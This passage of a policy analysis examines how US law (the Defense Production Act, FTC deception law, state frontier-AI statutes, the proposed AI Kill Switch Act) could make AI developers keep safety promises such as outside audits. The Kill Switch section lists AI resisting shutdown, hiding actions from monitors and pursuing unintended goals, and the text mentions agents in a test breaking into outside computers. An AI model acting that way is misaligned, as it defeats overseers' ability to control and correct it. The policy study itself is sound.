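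Many outlets carried the story, but they rely on the Post and so seem to add no independent confirmation. Some also retell it more loosely than others. The subheading of Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia* says officials floated the idea to Trump. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, a fuller summary though from a gaming site, says it is unclear whether the idea reached Trump or Vice President Vance, or whether anyone passed it on to Nvidia. It also cites a person familiar with the board's thinking, who said the board did not see the discussions as a threat.

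The president's own involvement is much better established. Trump said publicly that he had been in touch with the board and "convinced them" to bring Huang back. The board said it had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" before deciding that Huang's return carried no national security risk. Senators from both parties then asked who had given that input.

The report is a reason to worry about the Act, but it is far from proof that anyone misused it. The Daily Beast's *Leak Reveals Pentagon Pete's Wild Plan to Reinstate Sex-Mad CEO* reports that Bill Greenwalt, an expert on the Act at the American Enterprise Institute, told the Post that the law did not support tying Nvidia up in government contracts for this purpose, and that restricting its exports would have given the administration more leverage. A threat can work even when the order behind it would fail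 in court, since a board may give in rather than lose a year's sales while it sues. But Trump seems to have got what he wanted by telephone.

The episode also weakens the case for confining the Act to military production, because officials reportedly threatened to use it for that purpose. They could have made the same threat even if the Act excluded AI safety. The House renewal bill would require a declared emergency for rated orders, which would have made such a threat harder to carry out.

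Relying on voluntary pledges also leaves companies with unchecked power. Cato warns that the government could declare a model unfit for release and that the public "must take its word for it". Under the accord, the public must take a company's word that a model is fit for release, and the company also need not publish its reasons or hear an appeal. Government power is more frightening, since Meta cannot imprison anyone. But a hospital that loses its records to an AI-driven attack never agreed to the developer's safety policy and cannot take its business elsewhere. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who also think voluntary commitments are insufficient. They want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to require testing and independent audits for access to their markets, which would check the companies without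 giving the White House any new power.

### What the next president could do

In an April 2022 opinion piece in The Hill about Biden's use of the Act for minerals, Eli Lehrer asked readers who liked the environmental results how they would feel if a future president made "exactly the same determination" about coal. Almost exactly four years later, Trump made such a determination for coal supply chains, one of the energy measures described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump’s DPA Play*. The R Street Institute's *Stop Misusing and Abusing the Defense Production Act* lists Lehrer as the author of the 2022 piece.

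Lehrer's prediction was a good one, and something similar could happen with AI. If one president can use the Act to make developers install safeguards, another might claim the power to make them remove some. The Pentagon has already threatened to use the Act against Anthropic because the company limits military use of its models. In 2023, NTU worried that later administrations might impose rules to suit their "ideological or policy preferences", and that companies would hesitate to build an expensive chip factory that any president could redirect.

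The milder problem is that a duty imposed under the Act may not last. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on taking office, and the Act itself expires if Congress doesn't renew it. A company deciding whether to hire a permanent audit team might reasonably wait to see whether a new order survives.

Some orders do survive a change of president, however, as when Biden let Trump's meatpacking order stand. Restraint by one president would also probably do little to restrain the next. Energy production had been in the Act's definition for four decades before Biden used it, so Trump did not need Biden's example to help coal, and the officials who threatened Anthropic served a president who had thrown out Biden's AI order. A pledge is less permanent than an order, because the company can rewrite it without waiting for an election. A duty that lasts two years may be worth having if the most dangerous models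 are likely to arrive within that time, but it is a poor basis for a stable system of inspection.

### Candor under compulsion

Developers learn what a new model can do before anyone else, and an official who has never seen the model may not know what to ask. Much of the useful information therefore has to come from people who volunteer it. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner cites the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that has voluntary agreements with most frontier developers to test their models before launch. The piece calls the office an "early alert system" and says more confrontational regulation would have been disastrous.

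Forcing AI companies to disclose safety information might do damage. A company that fears prosecution has its lawyers write the answers, and they answer only the question asked. Worse, a company that must report every alarming test result has a reason to run fewer tests. NTU adds that handing sensitive data to the government creates a security risk.

There is little evidence that compulsory reporting discourages voluntary cooperation, and what there is points mildly the other way. OpenAI and Anthropic were subject to Biden's reporting requirement, yet by the end of 2024 they had also agreed to give the AI Safety Institute access to their models. But these two companies are unusually forthcoming, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how others would act, and they may have cooperated partly in the hope of avoiding stricter rules.

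Today's cooperation is not free of pressure either. When an official like Michael says that uncooperative companies may face export controls, a developer that opens its models to government testers might be acting out of public spirit or fear. If fear makes companies guarded, unwritten threats should make them at least as guarded as a written order would, since an order tells them what they have to disclose.

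An order enforcing the accord's promise of an outside auditor would face the same problem to a lesser degree. The government doesn't need anyone's goodwill to find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but the auditor will learn less from engineers who expect every remark to reach a federal agency. An order could require the company to send the agency only the auditor's conclusions. That would protect those conversations but make it harder for the agency to tell a thorough audit from a lenient one.

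## The case for ordinary law instead of emergency powers

Someone can accept every objection to the Defense Production Act and still think an AI company should have to hire the outside auditor it promised. On this third view, the duty should come from ordinary law, either a statute passed by Congress or a state, or existing civil law. A statute can specify in advance what the company must do, who will inspect it and what the penalty is for failing to comply. But the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) points out, so for now this view relies on consumer-protection law, a few state laws and several bills.

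### Suing over a broken promise

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. A company that publicly promises a safeguard and does not provide it may break this law, even if the promise was voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought cases of this kind since the late 1990s, many of them against companies whose websites and apps did not follow their own privacy policies. A case about AI safety promises would apply the same legal theory to a new kind of promise.

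To prove deception under its 1983 policy statement, the FTC must show that a company said, did or left out something likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

Suppose one of the six companies that signed the accord at the White House still has no outside auditor at the end of 2027. The company would reply that it only said it "believes" each company "should" have one. A statement of belief can mislead if the speaker doesn't hold the belief, or if a reasonable reader takes it to imply some fact, but both are hard to show here. The word "should" also isn't a promise to act. The accord's last line is firmer and would give the FTC a stronger case, but the agency would still have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and probably few people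 chose a chatbot because of the accord.

A case based on a company's own publications would be easier. If a developer's report on a new model says that an outside evaluator tested it, and nobody did, the company has made a false claim about the past in a document that business customers may well read before they buy. However, a company can protect itself by promising less or by using vaguer language.

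The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company violates it, as when Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion over alleged breaches of a 2012 privacy order. The 2012 order is also a useful precedent for the auditor promise, since it required Facebook to have an outside assessor review its privacy program every two years for 20 years. So a successful case could legally require a company to hire an auditor, but the requirement would apply only to that company.

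On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. No complaint or settlement seems to have followed by early December, and it isn't publicly clear whether the inquiry concerns broken promises or something else.

### What three states require

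State legislatures have dealt with the vagueness problem by making developers put their promises in writing. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. The company still chooses most of what it promises, but the state can penalize it for not following the framework. The company may rewrite the framework, much as Anthropic rewrote its pledge to pause, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

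Illinois and New York have passed similar laws. Illinois's law also requires an annual outside audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first.

| Law | Main duty | Who must comply | Maximum penalty | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million; some duties also cover smaller ones | $1 million per violation | Not required, but the framework must describe any use of outside assessors |
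| California SB 813 (signed September 2026) | The state must publish criteria for approving expert auditors by January 2028 | A state agency, and auditors that seek its approval | None for developers | Optional |
| Illinois SB 315 (in force from January 2027) | Publish a framework and a report on each new model; undergo an annual audit from January 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Required |
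| New York RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not required |

Illinois's SB 315 settles most of what the accord leaves open about the auditor. It sets the date for audits at 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report, and the state's attorney general can ask for the report itself. The law covers developers whether or not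 they signed the accord at the White House, so it would also apply to Microsoft and Amazon if they train large enough models.

The scope of the audit is less certain. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of the developer's compliance with the law and an assessment of its internal compliance controls. Crowell & Moring describes a broader audit, in which auditors examine the models' risks and the measures against them. The accord's auditor is supposed to judge whether the controls work. If Skadden's narrower reading is right, an Illinois auditor could pass a company that had followed a weak framework.

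The penalties are also small for companies of this size, and a $1 million fine could easily cost less than a month's delay. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that both Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits. If the attorney general is busy or uninterested, a developer might skip an audit without being fined.

SB 813, one of California's two AI audit laws of September 2026, lets the state designate auditors with proven expertise as "independent verification organizations", but it does not require any developer to hire one or undergo an audit, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). These organizations may accept market-rate fees from the company they assess, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. The state is to develop procedures for suspending or removing auditors that misbehave.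 The other law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence and transparency, as CIO Dive reported when Governor Gavin Newsom signed it.

So SB 813 would help a company that wanted to keep the accord's promise, and help the public tell a serious auditor from a friendly one, but it would do little about a company that preferred to have no auditor. Its one mild incentive is that if someone sued a developer over harm from a model, the fact that an audit met the state's standards would be relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

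New York's RAISE Act adds the least to the auditor promise. It requires no audit, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it also lacks protections for whistleblowers, who are often best placed to know that a company is ignoring its framework. The 72-hour deadline is its clearest improvement on California's law, which generally allows 15 days.

### Federal attempts to override the states

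Washington has so far tried harder to override state AI laws than to match them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the broadest attempt, a ten-year moratorium on such laws, from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trump then tried to act without Congress. His Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous".

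On 1 July 2026, the FTC voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, responded that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". EPIC seems to be right, since a policy statement is not a statute and a court would have to accept the FTC's theory before it displaced any state law. But a state may weaken its law before a court rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how Colorado replaced its law in May with a weaker one based on notices, while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending.

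The more serious threat to the Illinois audit is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. As introduced in July, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including third-party audits. A court might have to decide whether a duty that Illinois enacted in 2026 and starts enforcing in 2028 counts as "new". On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would instead set a federal minimum and leave stricter state laws in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

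The industry's argument for a single standard is reasonable up to a point. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, told a panel on 1 December that states could define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most (Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His argument is stronger against rules for everyday AI products than against the frontier laws, which are fairly similar to one another and apply their main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Illinois has also planned for a federal standard. Its law lets the state list federal rules at least as strict as its own, and developers can then comply with both by following the federal ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

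### The AI Kill Switch Act

State laws mostly require companies to produce documents, and none of the duties described so far would let an official stop a dangerous model. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a federal bill that would. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in the text Lieu's office posted, would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. The bill covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing power, if the company that offers them to others earned at least $500 million from them the year before.

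The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a company to act if the Secretary determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these would count, provided it happened outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended behavior by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage;
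- the system hiding a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, where the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The finding must concern an incident that has already happened, so the Secretary could not order a shutdown merely because a model seemed likely to cause a disaster. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), gives a looser impression by referring to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". However, the incident need not have hurt anyone. A deployed model that hid a trivial action from its monitor would seem to qualify. The main protection against overreaction is the requirement that the order be proportionate to the incident.

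A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, far more than the Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine.

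Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced the bill. That attack began inside a structured test, with a model OpenAI had not released. One could argue that it left the test when the agents reached someone else's computers, but a company's lawyers would argue the opposite. An amendment could close this gap by covering any incident that affects outsiders, wherever it started.

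In late November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unpassed bills expire. That looks unlikely, but Lieu joins the House Democratic leadership in January and could introduce it again. Even if the bill passed, it would not require an outside auditor, so the accord's third layer would remain voluntary.

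### A permanent review agency

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, wants an official who can act before an incident as well as after one. He wrote *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) in July, after a Commerce Department export order had led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. He thinks the government used a blunt tool because it had no standard way to check a security claim and no milder remedy. In his view, Congress would have to create both a body that can evaluate models, so that officials don't act on untested claims, and a legal power to act on its findings, so that they don't have to improvise with laws that don't fit.

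Rasser would build the agency on CAISI, the federal testing office. The agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, use outside evaluators to validate the findings, and put them in writing. For a credible and acute threat, it could carry out a 72-hour emergency review and issue a temporary order. Independent validation and a full written decision would follow within 30 days. If the agency missed its deadline, the order would lapse.

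The remedies would become stricter as the danger increased. A company with a narrow flaw in its safeguards might only have to patch it and monitor the result. If a model gave moderate help to people with bad intentions, the company might have to restrict access and keep better logs. A highly dangerous capability with safeguards that users could get around would justify restrictions until the company fixed the safeguards, and only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order. Courts could review any of these remedies, and the government would bear the burden of proof.

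Developers test their own models for months, but Rasser argues that 72 hours would be enough for the agency because it would only be checking one specific claim against results it already had from the 30-day review. That seems right for a reported flaw in a known model, but less convincing for a new kind of behavior that nobody had thought to test for.

The agency would also accredit the outside evaluators, so somebody other than the company would decide who counts as independent under the auditor promise. To keep the industry from capturing the agency, Rasser proposes fixed and staggered terms for its leaders, limits on moving between the agency and the companies, several competing evaluators, public findings, and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. The Government Accountability Office would review the agency, and Congress would have to renew it periodically. He points to proposals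 for a budget of $100 million a year. CAISI has about 30 staff and has had roughly $30 million in total since 2024.

On balance, Rasser's agency seems a clear improvement on the current arrangement, in which a rival's private complaint to a cabinet secretary can start the process that takes a model off the market. Written findings and a right of appeal would make favoritism easier to detect. But his claim that the risk of capture would be "strictly less" is too strong. A permanent agency makes thousands of small decisions that few people outside the industry follow, and companies could gradually shape those in ways they could not shape a single emergency order. Fixed terms also give little protection if a president can dismiss the agency's leaders anyway.

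### Slow, uneven and open to lobbying

One objection to ordinary law is that it may come too late. The first Illinois audit is more than a year away, and Fist and colleagues' estimate implies that AI's cyber capabilities would double at least twice before it began. Congress may take even longer. Democrats won both chambers in November, but their 56 Senate seats are short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster and the two-thirds needed to override a veto from a president who dislikes binding AI rules. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain or whether it should displace state law.

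Emergency powers are not always much quicker. Companies were about to start reporting under Biden's order three months after he signed it, and SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it. But a president who wants to act can get to a signature much sooner than a legislature can. The current president doesn't want to, so the states are the only governments now adding binding duties of this kind.

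The unevenness across states is less of a problem for audits than it appears, because a developer usually has one set of safety practices for the whole country. An audit done for Illinois therefore covers the practices used in other states too, and anyone can read the published summary. The revenue threshold is a bigger gap. A well-funded start-up could train a very capable model before it had much revenue, and the audit duty would not apply to it.

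Utah's experience with lobbying is discouraging. Its HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, unseated a sitting state senator in June and plans to reintroduce the legislation. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though CCIA had asked him to veto it.

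Executive action is open to the same pressure, and fewer people are involved in the decision. According to Slaughter and May, after Trump pulled his May order on early access to new models, the White House cut the government's access window from 90 days to 30 to meet industry concerns. By Rasser's account, the June export order began when Amazon's chief executive called the Treasury Secretary about a competitor's models.

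## Whether the Act can compel safety reports

A president has used the Defense Production Act only once to turn part of an AI safety pledge into a legal duty. In January 2024, the Biden administration relied on section 705, which lets the government collect information, to make developers report how they trained, protected and tested their most powerful models. The duty lasted about a year, and no court seems to have ruled on it before Trump revoked the order behind it. It is therefore still unclear whether the duty was lawful, and the answer probably depends on what information the government requests and why.

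### The wording of section 705

Section 705, codified in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president obtain information from "any person" and do so "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Officials can demand documents, make a company write reports and keep records, inspect its premises and property, and question its staff under oath. Often they just send a questionnaire. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, surveys whole industries this way.

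The president's power to demand information is limited mainly by its purpose. He may demand what is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration" of the Act and the orders made under it. For example, officials might check whether a company has filled a rated order on time, or whether an industry needs a subsidy to keep supplying the armed forces. In 2003 Congress added that the power "includes" gathering information for "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support national defense. The words "in his discretion" make it hard to dispute how much information a president needs, but they don't obviously let him demand it for a purpose outside the Act.

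The president's regulations must also require officials, before they start an inquiry, to define its scope and purpose and confirm that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

A person who willfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress last raised the fine in 1992, from $1,000. A large company would probably worry more about court orders. If it ignores a subpoena, a federal judge can order it to comply and punish it for contempt if it still refuses. Section 705 sets no maximum penalty for contempt. Section 706 also lets the government ask a court for an injunction against any violation of the Act, including one that is about to happen.

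If a company asks the government to keep information confidential, the government must do so unless the president determines that withholding it is against the interest of national defense. An official who leaks the information faces the same penalty as a company that refuses to answer. Confidentiality should make companies more candid, but it also means that a report under section 705 cannot replace the public reports that companies promised in 2023.

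The Act's text extends this power for two years after the Act expires, so the December deadline matters less here than for rated orders.

### What Biden's order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them. These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good at, or could easily be modified to be good at, tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.

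That definition is hard to apply before anyone has tested a model, so the order also set numerical thresholds (Federal Register, 2023). Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

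Anyone who acquired or owned a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 11 and a half days, although real training runs are slower. The reports would therefore have shown the government roughly where a company could train a covered model, even if the company had not yet announced one.

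The reports on models dealt with three of the eight promises from 2023:

| Promise in 2023 | What the company had to report | What stayed voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | Results of safety tests, and what the company did to improve them | Fixing the problems, or delaying the release |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Who owns and holds the weights, and the physical and cyber protections around them | How strong the protections are |
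| Share information about risks | All of the above, plus current and planned training, to the federal government | Sharing with other companies |

So the only one of these promises that the order made fully compulsory was to share information with the government. Companies had to describe their testing and security, but the order set no standard that either had to meet.

It is unclear whether the order required companies to run tests. It asked for the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. (Red-team testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful.) A company that had never tested whether its model could copy itself could apparently comply by saying so. Once the National Institute of Standards and Technology had written guidance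 on testing, companies would have had to report how their models performed in tests based on it. One could read that requirement as implying a duty to run those tests, but it would be an indirect way to create one.

### From one survey to a quarterly duty

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models, according to the introduction to its proposed rule, published that September (Federal Register, 2024). In its press release on the rule, BIS called this a "pilot survey". It may have been both mandatory and a pilot, since an agency can test its questions on companies that are legally required to answer them.

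BIS wrote that it had collected information through the survey, so at least some companies responded. Because of the confidentiality rule, the public doesn't know what they said or whether BIS acted on it. But while the duty lasted, it met all three parts of the test for an enforceable promise: companies had to answer, BIS could inspect their records to check the answers, and refusing was a crime.

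The proposed rule of 11 September 2024 would have replaced the single survey with a permanent routine:

1. Every quarter, a company would tell BIS whether it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to within six months.
2. BIS would send it questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. It would have seven days to answer any follow-up questions.
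4. A company with no more activities of this kind would confirm that each quarter for seven quarters, and could then stop.

BIS kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for models but narrowed the one for clusters by raising the minimum connection speed between machines from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It left biological models to a separate survey. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and that the 10^26 minimum exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The rule therefore mostly covered models that companies were about to build, and BIS expected more companies to cross the thresholds.

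The questions would have covered the order's three subjects (training, weights and test results) and any activities or risks of concern to national security. They would also have covered "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models. BIS listed this among the subjects the order mandated, but section 4.2 does not include it. This addition would have let officials ask about almost any part of a company's safety work, including its outside auditors.

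The law firm Winston & Strawn explained in *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) that, under the existing rules, companies had to report only after BIS sent them a survey. The proposal would have required them to report without waiting for one. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, welcomed this as a "promising first step" in its *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*.

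The burden would have been small for companies of this size. BIS expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours per company if all 15 had to file. That is far more than the 11 hours an average response takes in BIS's ordinary surveys, but still only a fraction of one employee's working year.

BIS had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Commerce's spring 2025 agenda still listed the rule under "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). Commerce seems to have neither finalized the rule nor formally withdrawn it. The entry was probably a leftover, because the administration has preferred voluntary oversight ever since.

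Revoking the order removed an instruction to use section 705 but did not remove the power to use it. BIS had also based the proposed rule on the Act and on Obama's Executive Order 13603, which gives Commerce its general authority under the Act. A future Commerce Secretary could therefore probably send AI companies another survey without a new order from the president.

### Studying an industry or supervising it

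Critics and defenders of the reporting duty Biden imposed agree that section 705 lets the government question companies. They disagree about whether these questions served the Act's purposes, or whether the government was instead supervising AI safety through its power to collect information.

In the proposed rule, BIS argued that the questions were about the defense industry. Military manufacturers already use AI to steer equipment and interpret signals, and more capable models could improve their products. The government therefore needs to know which companies are building such models and whether it should stimulate more development. It also needs to know whether the models are reliable, because an unpredictable one could cause a fatal accident, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. It has to prepare for enemies who use AI to develop weapons, so it needs to know about any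 dangerous capabilities developers have found.

Most of this is fairly convincing. Any army that buys software has good reason to ask whether it works and whether someone can tamper with it. The link is less direct for dangerous capabilities. If tests showed that a model makes it easier to design a new pathogen, the government might respond by paying for more vaccine production, which is the sort of spending Title III is for.

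However, BIS went beyond that argument when it wrote that the reports would help the government ensure "that adequate safeguards are in place" against theft and misuse. In its press release, it also spoke of making sure that AI technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", though no law had set such standards. These statements describe a regulator's work, and a company's lawyers would surely have quoted them.

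BIS could also have argued more simply that the government needs to know what a model can do to a power grid in order to protect the grid. This may have been its best argument. Congress has made the protection of critical infrastructure part of the definition of national defense, and Biden's order invoked it. But when BIS quoted the definition, it left out the sentence that mentions critical infrastructure.

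Mehra accepts that section 705 was a plausible source for the reporting duty and that its language is broad. But she argues that the president has discretion only in administering the Act as Congress wrote it, which she takes to mean ensuring the supply of goods and services critical to defense. She thinks the reports Biden required were more useful for designing future regulation than for that purpose, and BIS's talk of standards gives her some support.

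Other parts of her case are weaker. She quotes passages of Biden's order about labeling AI content, discrimination and lost jobs, but section 4.2 required no reports on any of those. She also objects that the order "targets abstract knowledge", whereas earlier presidents had dealt with production and supply. This objection is odd because a power to collect information can only collect knowledge.

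Mehra would allow some compulsory reporting too. She thinks courts would probably defer to a president who made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Biden's order had a similar requirement on the protection of model weights. A new order with a narrower list of questions and a clearer defense purpose might therefore satisfy her, even if it required much of the same paperwork.

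*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), a Lawfare analysis of whether a president could force companies to submit new models for vetting, takes a stricter view. Ball and Frazier call Title VII a "potpourri" of provisions meant to help run the Act, with a marginal role compared with Titles I and III. They read the information power as mainly a way to find weak points in supply chains that could matter in a war or similar emergency, though they acknowledge that Commerce can use it to assess the industrial base.

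Defenders of a broader reading can point out that the president's power under the Act "includes" industry studies, which suggests that a study is one example of what the president may do, not the limit. They can also cite the words "require such reports and the keeping of such records", which fit a continuing duty at least as well as a single questionnaire.

Established practice also supports using the Act to compel these reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, a 2025 notice extending its survey program, puts the program at 28,000 respondents and 308,000 hours of work. BIS planned to collect the AI reports under this program, whose stated authority is section 705. The surveys mostly cover subjects such as employment, finances, supply chains and research, but some include a few unusual questions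 tailored to the industry or the agency that requested the survey. Questions about testing AI models for bioweapons risks would be very unusual, though, so the program is better precedent for requiring AI companies to respond than for asking everything BIS wanted to ask.

The early history of section 705 partly supports both sides. Congress once included a paragraph in the section about information that the Office of Price Stabilization had obtained under it by 1953. The government had therefore used the power to help control prices, which is a form of supervision. But another title of the Act authorized those controls at the time. The Act contains no AI safety rules for officials to enforce, so a demand for information has to serve something else the Act allows, such as a subsidy, a rated order or an industry study.

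The difference between one survey and a permanent duty seems less important, because section 705 doesn't specify how often the government may ask. If BIS may send a survey in January, it could presumably send an updated one in April, which would be much like the proposed quarterly rule. The rule's open-ended fourth subject is harder to defend, because officials are supposed to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they begin.

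The other precondition could be an obstacle today. Most frontier developers now voluntarily let CAISI, the federal testing office, examine their models. A company could therefore argue that a federal agency already has adequate data and that BIS may not demand it again. The government could answer that CAISI has only what the companies chose to show it. If the company's argument succeeded, voluntary cooperation would have the awkward effect of making the same information harder to compel later.

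Section 705 probably authorizes a well-drafted survey about the capabilities, security and reliability of models that matter to defense. Its authority for a general duty to report on AI safety is much more doubtful. Doctrines such as the major questions doctrine would determine how closely judges examine the difference.

### Whether the government can demand the model itself

Biden's order required companies to give the government information about their models, but not the models themselves. If a company reports that its model failed to break into a test network, officials have to trust the company's account of the test, and running the model themselves would be a better check.

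Ball and Frazier conclude that compelled disclosure of a model "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities". Titles I and III cover contracts and financial support, and in their view the information power in Title VII is for inspecting a company's books, records and property. They also think a president would struggle to justify vetting a model with little direct connection to a specific defense effort.

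A government lawyer might reply that section 705 lets officials run a company's model, because it allows them to inspect property, a model is property, and running a model is the only useful way to inspect it. The weights are a very long list of numbers, and looking at them would tell an inspector almost nothing. This reading is possible, but it derives a broad power from a single word.

Taking a copy of a model's weights would be harder to justify than testing the model on the company's own computers. Section 705 lets a company keep its original records where they are if it gives the government a certified copy or agrees with it on what the records contain. That arrangement makes sense for an account book, because the company can carry on its business after the book is copied. But a copy of a model's weights is the product itself, and whoever holds it can run the model. Demanding the weights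 would look a lot like using the power to requisition property, which Congress let expire in 1953.

Ball and Frazier would avoid the problem by having developers voluntarily submit models to CAISI, perhaps two or three weeks before release. They say the biggest "if" in the plan is whether companies would agree, but they think companies have reasons to, since none would want to explain why it had skipped a federal test just before a wave of cyberattacks. That incentive is real for a well-known company but weaker for a developer with no reputation to protect, and the government would have no legal remedy if a company stopped cooperating.

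### The outside auditor and section 705

Suppose a company that signed the 2026 accord hires an outside auditor, who reports that the company's monitoring missed half of the hacking attempts in a test. Commerce could probably obtain the report, because it is an existing record and bears directly on whether the armed forces or a power company could safely use the model. An audit about political bias would be much harder to connect to national defense. The company might have hired the auditor through its lawyers to claim legal privilege, which section 705 does not mention.

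Suppose another signer has hired no independent assessor. The government's best argument would be that section 705 allows it to "require such reports", and that producing a report often takes some work. A company answering a survey, for example, may have to gather figures it never had in one place before. On this view, an independent assessment is a report that takes more work.

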